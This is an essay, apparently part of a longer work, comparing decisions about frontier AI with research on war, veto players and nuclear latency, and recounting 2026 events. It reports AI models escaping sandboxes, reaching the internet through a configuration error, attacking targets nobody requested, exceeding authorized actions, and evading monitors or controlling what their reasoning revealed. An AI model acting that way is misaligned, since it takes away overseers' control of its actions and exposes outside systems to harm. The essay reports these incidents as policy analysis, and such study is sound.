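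### OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's choice to release GPT-6 Astra is much easier to date. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when told only the goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, after several days of new test results. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

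Further tests strengthened the case. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 newer ones in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during that test. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protective barrier and ran commands on the underlying computer. On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

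Two days later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organizations got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow within days. OpenAI reserved the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to more people working on defense. The public announcement has a clear date, but OpenAI released the model in several steps, each of which it could delay or limit.

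Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on a release. An internal safety group advises him but cannot block him, and the board can reverse his decision. OpenAI said in the framework that it expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. Constantin (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, so these roles may have changed by September.

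OpenAI could revise its own rules while Astra was approaching the limit those rules set. A personalist ruler has similar freedom to change the rules for going to war, whereas a democratic leader usually needs other people to agree. But revisions can also tighten rules, and OpenAI did add protections. Constantin put the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20 percent.

OpenAI's leaders also had more test data than most heads of government have before a war. In tests designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of prohibited requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps to see whether the models would attack nearby security systems instead of solving a difficult task. Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to in 56 percent of these tests, while Astra never did.

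In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it revealed in its written reasoning and could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. If the safeguards failed after release, OpenAI could switch the model off, as Anthropic did with its own models in June, but could not undo an attack already carried out.

Releasing Astra resembled ordering an attack in that a small group made the choice, knew it was dangerous and acted on a particular day. But OpenAI was selling a product and trying to prevent harm, whereas a leader who starts a war intends to use or threaten force. OpenAI also had no enemy whose resistance it had to predict, and it stood to earn money if everything went well.

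The framework allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more cautious than the other company. Even with those conditions, using this clause would count as racing. OpenAI did not invoke it in either of its September announcements on Astra's safety.

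### Attacks on a rival's AI program

An attack on another country's AI program is itself a use of force, so the research on war applies to it directly. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, examines how to avert such attacks in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He focuses mainly on preventive attacks, in which a state tries to stop a rival before it grows stronger. The attacker might bomb data centers, sabotage power supplies, corrupt the models or assassinate researchers.

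In Mueller's account, something must first make a leader want to use force, and the leader must then conclude that attacking is better than waiting. The leader's beliefs about AI matter more than its real capabilities. In another chapter, James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. A leader with frightened advisers might never hear that argument, and might also hear exaggerated claims about how close a rival was to AGI. A leader who expected to copy the rival's work would have less reason to attack, and Mueller thinks China might take this approach.

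Mueller groups the ways of averting an attack into three strategies, the first of which he calls "protect and preempt". A country can harden its data centers, hide them, or build spares so that no single strike would achieve much. It has to pay for these measures in advance, and an attacker can still look for whatever it left unprotected. The strategy also includes striking the attacker's forces first, which could start the war it was meant to prevent.

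Under "threaten and respond", the country relies on the fear of retaliation. This may be cheaper, especially for the United States, which already has a military built to deter China. The threat is believable against a large missile attack but less so against minor sabotage, and it fails if the victim can't tell who was responsible. Retaliating only against the attacker's AI program might not deter a state that was losing the race, because it could be willing to sacrifice its own data centers to destroy its rival's better ones.

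In the "reassure and reward" strategy, the country tries to make peace more attractive to its rival, perhaps by sharing technology or letting outsiders see what it is building. But the rival may not believe the benefits will last. The strategies can also conflict, since a country cannot fully protect its data centers while also leaving them exposed in order to reassure others.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modeled on the nuclear standoff. If one state tried to gain a decisive lead through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, if those failed, with strikes on data centers. Knowing this, no state would try. They think large AI projects are already vulnerable enough to make something like this possible, and they want governments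 to make the threats clearer and the standoff more stable.

The main objection to deterrence by sabotage is that rivals may not know when to act or may be unable to do enough damage. Because AI advances gradually, an ordinary commercial system and a bid for dominance may look much the same from outside. A vague threat might make developers more careful, since they wouldn't know how far they could safely go, but it could also lead a nervous government to attack a harmless project. Mueller doubts that the United States could easily make its AI industry vulnerable enough for such deterrence to work. The industry is very large, has many duplicate facilities and belongs mostly to private companies. Deterrence would be more convincing if a dangerous project depended on a few identifiable sites.

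Regime type should still affect who attacks, because a leader whom nobody can punish risks less if an attack goes wrong. But secrecy weakens this effect, because voters and party elders cannot punish sabotage they never hear about. Datasets of military disputes may also omit such sabotage. Democracies have also attacked nuclear programs. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and most experts think that Israel and the United States together created Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges.

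### Ranking the decision points

The war findings should fit best where a head of government makes a deliberate, hard-to-reverse choice for strategic reasons. The ranking below is a judgment of how closely each moment matches that description, and it assumes that private companies still do most AI development. If a government took control of those companies, training and releasing models would rank higher.

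1. Attacking a rival's AI program fits best. An open attack is exactly what the conflict datasets record, although they may miss covert sabotage.
2. Founding a national project comes next because it resembles starting a bomb program. The fit is weaker if the project also promises large economic benefits.
3. Giving AI military authority involves the same leaders and some of the same fears as war, but they may give it in steps too small to notice.
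4. Releasing a model past a danger threshold can have a clear date and a responsible executive. He has commercial motives, however, and answers to different people than a head of government does.
5. Starting a large training run is also a deliberate choice, but executives can stop it before the model leaves the building.
6. Handing AI research to AI systems fits worst, because managers may do it gradually without ever deciding to.

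## When restraint is the choice that needs a decision

Peace between most countries continues unless someone with authority orders an attack. But if every president, legislator and board member ignored AI for a week, engineers would go on training models and investors would go on paying for them, so slowing AI development takes an order from someone with authority.

Many checks on a leader are powers to refuse. A legislature can prevent a war by refusing to fund it, but if it refuses to pass a law limiting the size of training runs, companies remain free to train models of any size. An institution that makes a country slow to attack its neighbors could therefore also make it slow to stop a dangerous technology.

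The reversal doesn't apply to every decision about AI. A head of government must still give an order to found a national project or to bomb a rival's data center. But frontier developers are already at work, and somebody would have to make them stop.

### Why more checks protect the default

The political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement a government needs before it can change its current policy. Presidents, legislative chambers and the parties in a coalition can all be veto players. In his theory, policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows, as their views move further apart, and as the members of each one become more united. Unity matters because opponents of a united party cannot win by persuading a few of its members.

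A democracy can have as few veto players as a dictatorship. Tsebelis counts only one in a Westminster system, such as Britain's, and only one in systems that a single party dominates. A British prime minister with a solid majority can change policy quickly, although voters may throw him out for it later. Weeks's explanation of war relied on that later punishment, whereas Tsebelis's theory concerns consent beforehand, and a country can have a lot of one and little of the other.

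Suppose three people must all approve any change of policy, and each independently has a one-half chance of approving a given proposal. A proposal to start a war then passes one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½), and so does a proposal to pause AI development. A ruler who decides alone, with the same chance of approving, would pass each proposal half the time. Requiring all three approvals therefore makes war less likely, but it also makes AI development more likely to continue without a pause.

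| Outcome | One ruler decides | Three people must all agree |
|---|---|---|
| War begins | 1 in 2 | 1 in 8 |
| AI development pauses | 1 in 2 | 1 in 8 |
| AI development continues | 1 in 2 | 7 in 8 |

The two extra veto holders make war four times less likely and raise the chance that AI development continues from 50 to 87.5 percent. Proposing a pause repeatedly improves its chances only slowly, and the models would keep improving in the meantime. If someone proposed a pause every year for five years and each vote were independent, the three would approve at least one pause with probability 49 percent, compared with 97 percent for the lone ruler.

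Assuming that the three decide independently often makes change look harder than it is. People who read the same alarming test results may change their minds together, and if the three always agreed, a pause would pass half the time, just as it would under one ruler. An Independent Institute review of Tsebelis's later book notes that many of his claims are conditional. For example, adding a veto player who always agrees with an existing one changes nothing.

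### Checks that can impose restraint

Some checks on power don't require everyone to agree. An injured customer can sue a developer without the president's permission, and a state can pass its own AI law. In the example, suppose that a court, a state legislature and a federal regulator could each impose a pause alone, and that each would independently do so with probability one half. The chance of a pause would then be seven in eight, and adding more checks of this kind would make restraint more likely.

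In practice, checks of this kind are weaker than they are in the arithmetic. A court usually acts after somebody has been hurt, and a state can regulate only companies with some connection to it. But courts and states can still reach companies that the executive would prefer to leave alone. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the ban's supporters warned that America would lose the race to China without it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and because both chambers had to agree, the states kept their power to restrain developers.

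Voters can also act directly. In the November 2026 elections, they passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). These measures may only move a data center to another county, but they did not need federal approval.

It is less clear how much liability can achieve. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the policy writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly causes. Mowshowitz agrees but doubts that lawsuits are enough, because "the incentives do not line up". A company that caused a catastrophe might owe far more than it could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it too little.

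A government can also change the default. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, so the medicine stays off the market while the agency is undecided. If developers needed a license for each very large training run, and the three people in the example all had to sign it, a run would go ahead one time in eight. China already makes providers of public chatbots pass a security assessment and register before release, largely to control political content. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) reports that the White House was planning in August 2026 to vet frontier models before wide release.

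Licensing AI training requires a new law, which, like any other, may fail in a country with many veto players. If it passes, the same veto players can block its repeal. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* describes the standard expectation that countries with more veto players are better at committing to a policy and worse at adapting it. If so, America might take years to require licenses for AI training and then keep the requirement long after a new president wanted to drop it.

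### Earlier cases of restraint

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on November 25, 1969, and the United States then destroyed its stockpile. As commander in chief he could do this without a vote in Congress, and he overruled the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted to keep some capability. The treaty that followed needed the Senate's consent. It opened for signature in April 1972, but the Senate didn't approve it until December 1974, partly because of a dispute over tear gas and herbicides under a related treaty. An elected leader could thus act about as freely as a dictator where the law let him decide alone, but he had to wait when he needed the Senate's consent.

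Nixon gave up relatively little when he renounced germ weapons, because no large industry depended on selling them and the United States already had nuclear weapons. AI restraint would cost private companies much more, so China's campaign against its technology companies is a closer comparison. On November 3, 2020, Chinese regulators halted what would have been the largest share sale in history, by the payments company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to start. In April 2021 they fined Ant's affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, and that July they pulled the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores. No Chinese court or legislature could have stopped them.

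China's campaign shows that a government with few checks can hold back profitable companies when it wants to. But the campaign was meant to discipline powerful companies, and it may even have helped AI development. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argued that Beijing used the campaign to push big technology companies toward "core technologies", including AI and driverless cars.

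Scientists have sometimes paused research before any government told them to. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for the research it funded.

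Berg's pause held with no law behind it, but he was dealing with a small field of academics who depended on public grants and had few products to sell. Genentech, one of the first companies built on the technique, was not founded until 1976. Frontier AI developers are also few and know one another well, but they compete to bring products to market, which the scientists at Asilomar did not have to do.

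### What developers and the White House did in 2026

Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing dangerous models, had committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A developer with no rivals would have no reason to set such a condition, so the change is good evidence of racing.

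Both leading companies nevertheless slowed some of their work that summer, after their models attacked outside computer systems. According to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), OpenAI announced a pause on August 18 and moved resources to safety because an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, a sealed test environment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company stopped reinforcement learning for deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and trainers reward success. Anthropic disclosed on August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had paused its riskier practice tasks for several weeks and halted cybersecurity evaluations by outsiders.

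Siegler compared the mood to a caution flag in motor racing, under which drivers slow down and may not overtake. He admitted the comparison was imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. Employees of frontier developers had meanwhile named the idea in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

Amodei took up the phrase on September 12. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives his two reasons for wanting to slow down. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two of safety work before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. His plan, which did not call for halting training, was to put independent evaluators inside each company, then coordinate standards and speed limits among companies in democracies,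 and finally seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the commentator Alberto, reports that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI and that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal. Joint speed limits were harder. Amodei warned that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support, probably because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Even without that obstacle, any company could wreck a common pause by refusing to join.

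OpenAI stopped again after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet on September 20. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its closed environments and fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune reports that training resumed on October 1 (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). On September 28, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

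President Trump refused to join in. Alberto quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". On September 26 he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). He sees the industry as critical to global competition and as an engine of the stock market, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*. He did sign an accord with six chief executives that month, but its safety audits are voluntary.

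The Chinese government was no keener on Amodei's plan. Alberto also quotes the Global Times, a state newspaper, which called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly.

### From October to early December

OpenAI did not reveal until October 23 that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told the groups it had since patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

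Anthropic announced a longer delay on November 30. It had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. No security incident had prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable.

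Six weeks is a real concession if American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller internal research continues, which will make up some of the lost time. The same article says that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. These moves may slow Anthropic more than the delay itself, because the company can't easily reverse them in January.

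Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's original schedule. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. The best evidence that the delay is genuine comes from a critic. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks in its stock market prospectus of October 26. A false statement there would expose the company to legal action, so it probably did postpone something, though the dates come from Anthropic itself.

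In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he now wants a law requiring risk assessments, audits and limits on how quickly AI may improve itself. According to Tech Trenches, he wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next. This would make slower development the default, even while officials were divided.

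Some critics want much more. The forecaster Eli Lifland doubts that a slowdown in one country could gain enough time, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the pause to seek an international agreement. He would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as America could without losing. His plan would require the kind of order that veto players can most easily block.

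Any American law must now get through a divided government. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need the votes of about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

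Democrats also compete among themselves for authority over AI. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a single committee to handle AI. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a similar panel in the House to protect their own authority. Still, bills that would require developers to follow a safety framework have supporters in both parties, according to Crowell & Moring, so a law is possible even if a strict one is unlikely.

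### Whether unchecked rulers are still the more dangerous ones

For decisions that need an order, such as attacking a rival's data centers or founding a crash program, the prediction from research on war still holds. But where companies are already pushing ahead, a ruler who needs nobody's consent can also stop them more easily. He may not want to. In the example, a lone ruler who favored a pause less than one time in eight would order it less often than the three people who must all agree. A personalist ruler's appetite for risk could well make him that reluctant. Xi Jinping showed in 2020 how quickly Beijing can restrain its technology companies, but he has not used that power to slow frontier AI.

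Events in the United States in 2026 fit the idea that restraint comes fastest from people who need little consent from others. Company executives ordered the pauses, and the executive branch, acting alone, forced Anthropic's models off the market in June. Congress, where many people must agree, had passed no limit on frontier training by early December. But company executives also had the earliest and best information about what their models were doing, which may explain their speed just as well.

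A person who can order restraint alone can also easily end it. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause without needing a legislative vote. An unchecked ruler could lift his ban just as freely, so his rivals would have little reason to slow down in return. Veto-player theory suggests that personalist regimes' AI policies will swing more widely in both directions, whereas the research on war would lead one to expect these regimes to race harder across the board. The theory also suggests that institutionalized regimes with many veto players will be slower to stop racing and, if they do pass a law to stop, slower to start again.

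## Nuclear latency as a closer comparison than the bomb or war

Japan has had the materials and expertise to build a nuclear weapon for decades, but no Japanese government has decided to build one. Political scientists call this nuclear latency, meaning that a country has the technical ability to make material for a nuclear weapon but has not built one. A country can become latent gradually while producing fuel for its power stations, without anyone deciding to seek the bomb. Advancing AI is therefore more like becoming latent than like starting a war or a weapons program.

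### The steps toward a bomb

A state that wants a tested nuclear weapon has to take roughly five steps, although it may work on several at once. South Africa built its weapons without taking the last step, testing.

| Step | Peaceful reasons to take it | Status once the state succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Run civilian reactors | Electricity, research, medical isotopes | Not latent, but has trained engineers |
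| Enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel | Making reactor fuel | Latent |
| Design a weapon | None | Latent, and closer to a bomb |
| Assemble a weapon | None | Nuclear-armed |
| Test it | Almost none, though India called its 1974 test peaceful | Nuclear-armed, and known to be |

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann explains in *Influence Without Arms* (2024) that latency begins at the second step because the explosive material is the hardest part to get. How latent a state is depends on how quickly its government could build a weapon if it chose to, which Sagan (2010) examines in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*.

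A state that makes reactor fuel may need little time to make weapon-grade uranium. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, and weapon-grade uranium usually exceeds 90 percent.

The last stretch of enrichment is shorter than these percentages suggest. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, and an enrichment plant has to remove nearly all of them. Fuel enriched to 4 percent has only 24 left, so most of the unwanted atoms are gone while the uranium is still in the civilian range. By the standard formula for enrichment effort, assuming the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235, a plant has done about two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90 percent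 when it reaches 4 percent, and about nine-tenths when it reaches 20 percent.

A state hedges when it deliberately keeps the option to build a weapon soon while putting off the decision. Hedging depends on the state's intention and doesn't correspond to any one step, so a latent state may be hedging or may only want fuel.

The scale researchers use to date bomb programs is also largely about intention. Singh and Way, whose dates Way and Weeks used, distinguish exploring, pursuing and acquiring nuclear weapons. A state explores them when its government seriously considers building them. It pursues them when it goes further, for example by making a cabinet-level decision or building equipment with no other use. It acquires them when it explodes a device or has a working weapon. The Netherlands has enriched uranium for decades without pursuing a bomb, whereas the United States was pursuing one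 in 1942, before it could make the material for it.

### Why so many states stopped

In the 1960s, forecasters expected dozens of countries to have nuclear weapons soon. Levite (2003), in *Never Say Never Again*, asked why this hadn't happened. He found that many states had hedged, and that others had gone through what he called nuclear reversal, in which a government slows or stops a weapons program it had approved. He gave most of the credit to the United States for creating a political climate that encouraged states to hold back, but he warned some might start again.

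Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, later argues that intelligence agencies and scholars had often seen a desire for weapons where there was little or none. They noticed activity that could lead to a bomb and failed to consider other motives for it. Levite knew this kind of analysis from inside a government, having been a senior official at Israel's Atomic Energy Commission from 2002 to 2007. This explanation partly competes with his earlier one, because American pressure deserves less credit if many of the countries suspected of seeking the bomb never wanted it.

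Hedgers also wait for different reasons, and Vipin Narang separates them into three kinds in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017). Technical hedgers face no serious threat and keep the option open because doing so takes little effort. Insurance hedgers, such as Japan and West Germany, rely on a nuclear-armed ally but worry that it may abandon them. An article in War on the Rocks describes how such allies raise the possibility of building a bomb, hoping that Washington will strengthen its commitment to them. Hard hedgers, such as India for many years, face a serious threat without an ally's protection, but their politicians don't agree on building a weapon.

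In Narang's account, states that have decided to build a weapon use other strategies. Sprinters, such as the Soviet Union and France, build as fast as they can because nobody is likely to stop them. Some states shelter behind a powerful country that tolerates their work, as Pakistan did behind the United States in the 1980s. Hiders, such as Iraq under Saddam Hussein, work in secret because they fear an attack.

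Narang's hard hedgers suggest that regime type should affect the decision to build a bomb more than it affects latency. A personalist ruler can go from hedging to building without other politicians' agreement. But this gives him no advantage in acquiring the capability if nobody at home objects to making reactor fuel.

### How many states have been latent

*Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) produced the main dataset on latency. Earlier estimates of the number of latent states ranged from 34 to 69, partly because researchers relied on rough indicators such as steel production and the number of chemists. By one of these measures, Colombia and Peru had the highest possible level of latency in 2001, although neither could make the material for a bomb. Fuhrmann and Tkach instead looked for enrichment and reprocessing plants, which make that material. They searched public records on the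 69 countries that had ever run a research reactor, and listed a plant only if at least two independent sources confirmed it.

They found 241 plants in 31 countries between 1939 and 2012. Ten of those countries went on to build nuclear weapons. Some later articles count more armed states. *How leader's type shapes the effect of nuclear latency on dispute involvement* (Jones, Mattiacci and Nordstrom, 2024) counts 13 that have deployed nuclear weapons, probably because it includes Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which inherited Soviet ones.

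Fuhrmann has since revised the data. A public copy, Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (2016), lists 253 plants, and his 2024 book covers 33 countries. According to Sverre Lodgaard's review of the book, 13 of them could make only laboratory quantities of material, ten could make enough for at least one bomb, and ten built nuclear weapons. On either count, roughly two-thirds of the countries that became latent never built a weapon.

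But latency was often less peaceful in purpose than the Dutch example suggests. In the 2015 data, 22 of the 31 countries had at least one plant with a military purpose, and 21 built at least one in secret. Any statistical result about latent states therefore mixes countries that wanted fuel with countries that wanted a bomb but hadn't finished one.

### What governments gain from latency

In 1977, the Yugoslav general Ivan Kukoč warned that his country would build nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter of Fuhrmann's book, uses his threat to introduce three ways a state without a bomb might deter others. It can threaten to build one, as Kukoč did, threaten to build one and use it later in the same war, or get so close to building one that an enemy isn't sure whether it already has.

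Researchers disagree about whether nuclear latency protects a country. Fuhrmann and Tkach found that it reduced a country's risk of becoming the target of a military dispute by nearly 40 percent. Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, found no such protection, and found that latent states were more likely to face American sanctions. Iran's experience supports Mehta and Whitlark. Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025. During a second war, in March 2026, Israeli analysts warned in INSS's *On Nuclear War* that Iran's government, if it survived, might conclude that only a bomb would protect it.

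Fuhrmann thinks the outcome depends on whether the state appears to be racing for a weapon. He studied pairs of rival countries from 1946 to 2010 and measured how similarly they voted at the United Nations before and after one of them became latent. Over the next six years, the rivals' positions moved 8 to 12 percent closer when the newly latent state showed restraint and 10 to 32 percent further apart when it was racing for a bomb. UN votes are only a rough guide to relations between rivals, but the contrast is large, and both groups of states had the same kind of plants.

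Latency can also help a weak state bargain with a strong one. *Leveraging Latency* (Volpe 2023) examines states that threatened to go nuclear to win concessions from superpowers. Such a state has to convince the superpower that it will build a bomb if it gets nothing and that it will stop if it gets what it wants. Its threat isn't credible if it has too little nuclear capability, and its promise to stop isn't credible if it has too much. Volpe therefore expects states with a moderate capability to get the best deals.

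A country that is behind in AI could try something similar by offering to hold back a project in exchange for chips or access to foreign models. But its promise would be hard to believe, since it could continue the work in an ordinary data center.

### Whether personalist rulers seek latency more often

Acquiring nuclear latency resembles AI racing more closely than anything a state does with that latency afterwards. *When personalism matters* (online May 2024; in print in *Cooperation and Conflict*, March 2026) provides the most direct evidence on regime type. It covers 1945 to 2000 and combines Fuhrmann and Tkach's data on enrichment and reprocessing plants with Way and Weeks's index of personalism.

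With other characteristics held at typical values, a country had an estimated 9.9 percent chance of being latent in a given year under a personalist ruler and 5.3 percent under any other government. The result also held in a stricter test that compared each country only with itself at other times, so lasting differences between countries don't fully explain it.

The article calls this the pursuit of latency, but it measures whether a country had at least a laboratory-scale plant running that year, so a ruler who inherited a plant counts the same as one who ordered it. It also stops counting states as latent once they have nuclear weapons. The many years in which the United States, Britain and France were armed and running large plants therefore appear to count as years without latency, which would lower the figure for non-personalist governments.

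Even so, the result can be roughly compared with the earlier findings on the bomb, though the two estimates come from different models and samples. Expressed as odds, the difference in latency is about 2 to 1, versus 5 or 6 to 1 for pursuing a bomb in Way and Weeks's draft. This fits the idea that a ruler's freedom from domestic checks matters less when a project has civilian uses and fewer people want to stop it. AI earns far more money than enriched uranium, so regime type may matter even less for the pace of ordinary AI development.

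### Which latent states start disputes

*When personalism matters* is mainly about what states do once they are latent. Like Weeks's study of autocracies, it examines whether one state starts a dispute with another in a given year. For an otherwise typical pair of countries, the chance of this was about 40 percent higher if the potential attacker was latent (0.021 percent, compared with 0.015 percent).

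The effect of latency grew as the ruler's score on the personalism index rose from 0 to 1, but it was statistically significant only above a score of about 0.66, and only at the lenient threshold of p < 0.10. In one of the article's robustness checks, the estimate for the combination of latency and personalism narrowly missed that threshold (p = 0.104). The proposed explanation is that latency emboldens rulers because they believe other countries will hesitate to attack a state that could respond by building a bomb, and that nobody in a personalist regime is in a position to question that belief.

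Jones and colleagues studied leaders' attitudes instead of the checks on them. They tested whether an index of each leader's willingness to use force, based on the leader's psychology, background and ideology, predicted which countries started disputes in a given year up to 2004. Among states without latency, hawkish leaders were more likely than dovish ones to start a dispute, although this result too was significant only at the 10 percent level. Among latent states, they found no clear difference between hawkish and dovish leaders, and latency was associated with more disputes under both.

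This surprised the researchers, who had expected hawks to make more use of latency than doves. They suggested afterwards that other countries become more careful around a hawk who could build a bomb, which leaves him fewer chances to start a fight, but take fewer precautions against a dove. They did not test this explanation.

One article finds that the type of ruler matters more once a state is latent, and the other finds that it stops mattering. The articles measure different things, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. A prime minister who likes using force may need parliament's approval, and a dictator whom nobody can stop may be cautious. Jones and colleagues controlled for how democratic each country was, but their measure did not separate personalist dictatorships from other dictatorships.

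Some tension remains because *When personalism matters* assumes that personalist rulers are usually hawks. If so, hawkishness should still have some effect among latent states, at least where nobody can restrain the leader. Jones and colleagues' averages could hide that effect. Their estimate for latent states was also very uncertain, and finding no difference in a small group of countries is weak evidence that none exists. Testing the disagreement would require data on hawkish and dovish leaders in both personalist and other latent states, and there may be too few cases.

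Both articles find that latent states start more disputes than other states. Fuhrmann and Tkach also found this, but in their data the link disappeared once they accounted for which states were actively seeking a bomb. *When personalism matters* makes the same adjustment and still finds the link, so the question isn't settled.

Applied to AI, these results are relevant to whether a country with advanced systems would bully its neighbors, but they don't show who would hurry to build such systems.

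### What AI development shares with latency

Civilian work on both nuclear power and AI brings a state closer to a military capability. An enrichment plant that supplies power stations does most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb, and a company that trains a model to find software flaws for its customers has built much of what an attacker would need. The civilian reasons are often genuine. RSIS (2026), from a Singapore school of international studies, reports that countries are considering their own enrichment plants because Russia controls more than 40 percent of the world's capacity and war has made the supply less secure.

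Outsiders therefore have trouble judging intentions. Levite's warning about nuclear analysts also applies to anyone trying to decide whether China is racing to superintelligence. An analyst who looks only for a military explanation for a new data center will probably find one. Analysts can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a military purpose, since most of the countries in Fuhrmann and Tkach's data had at least one plant with a military purpose.

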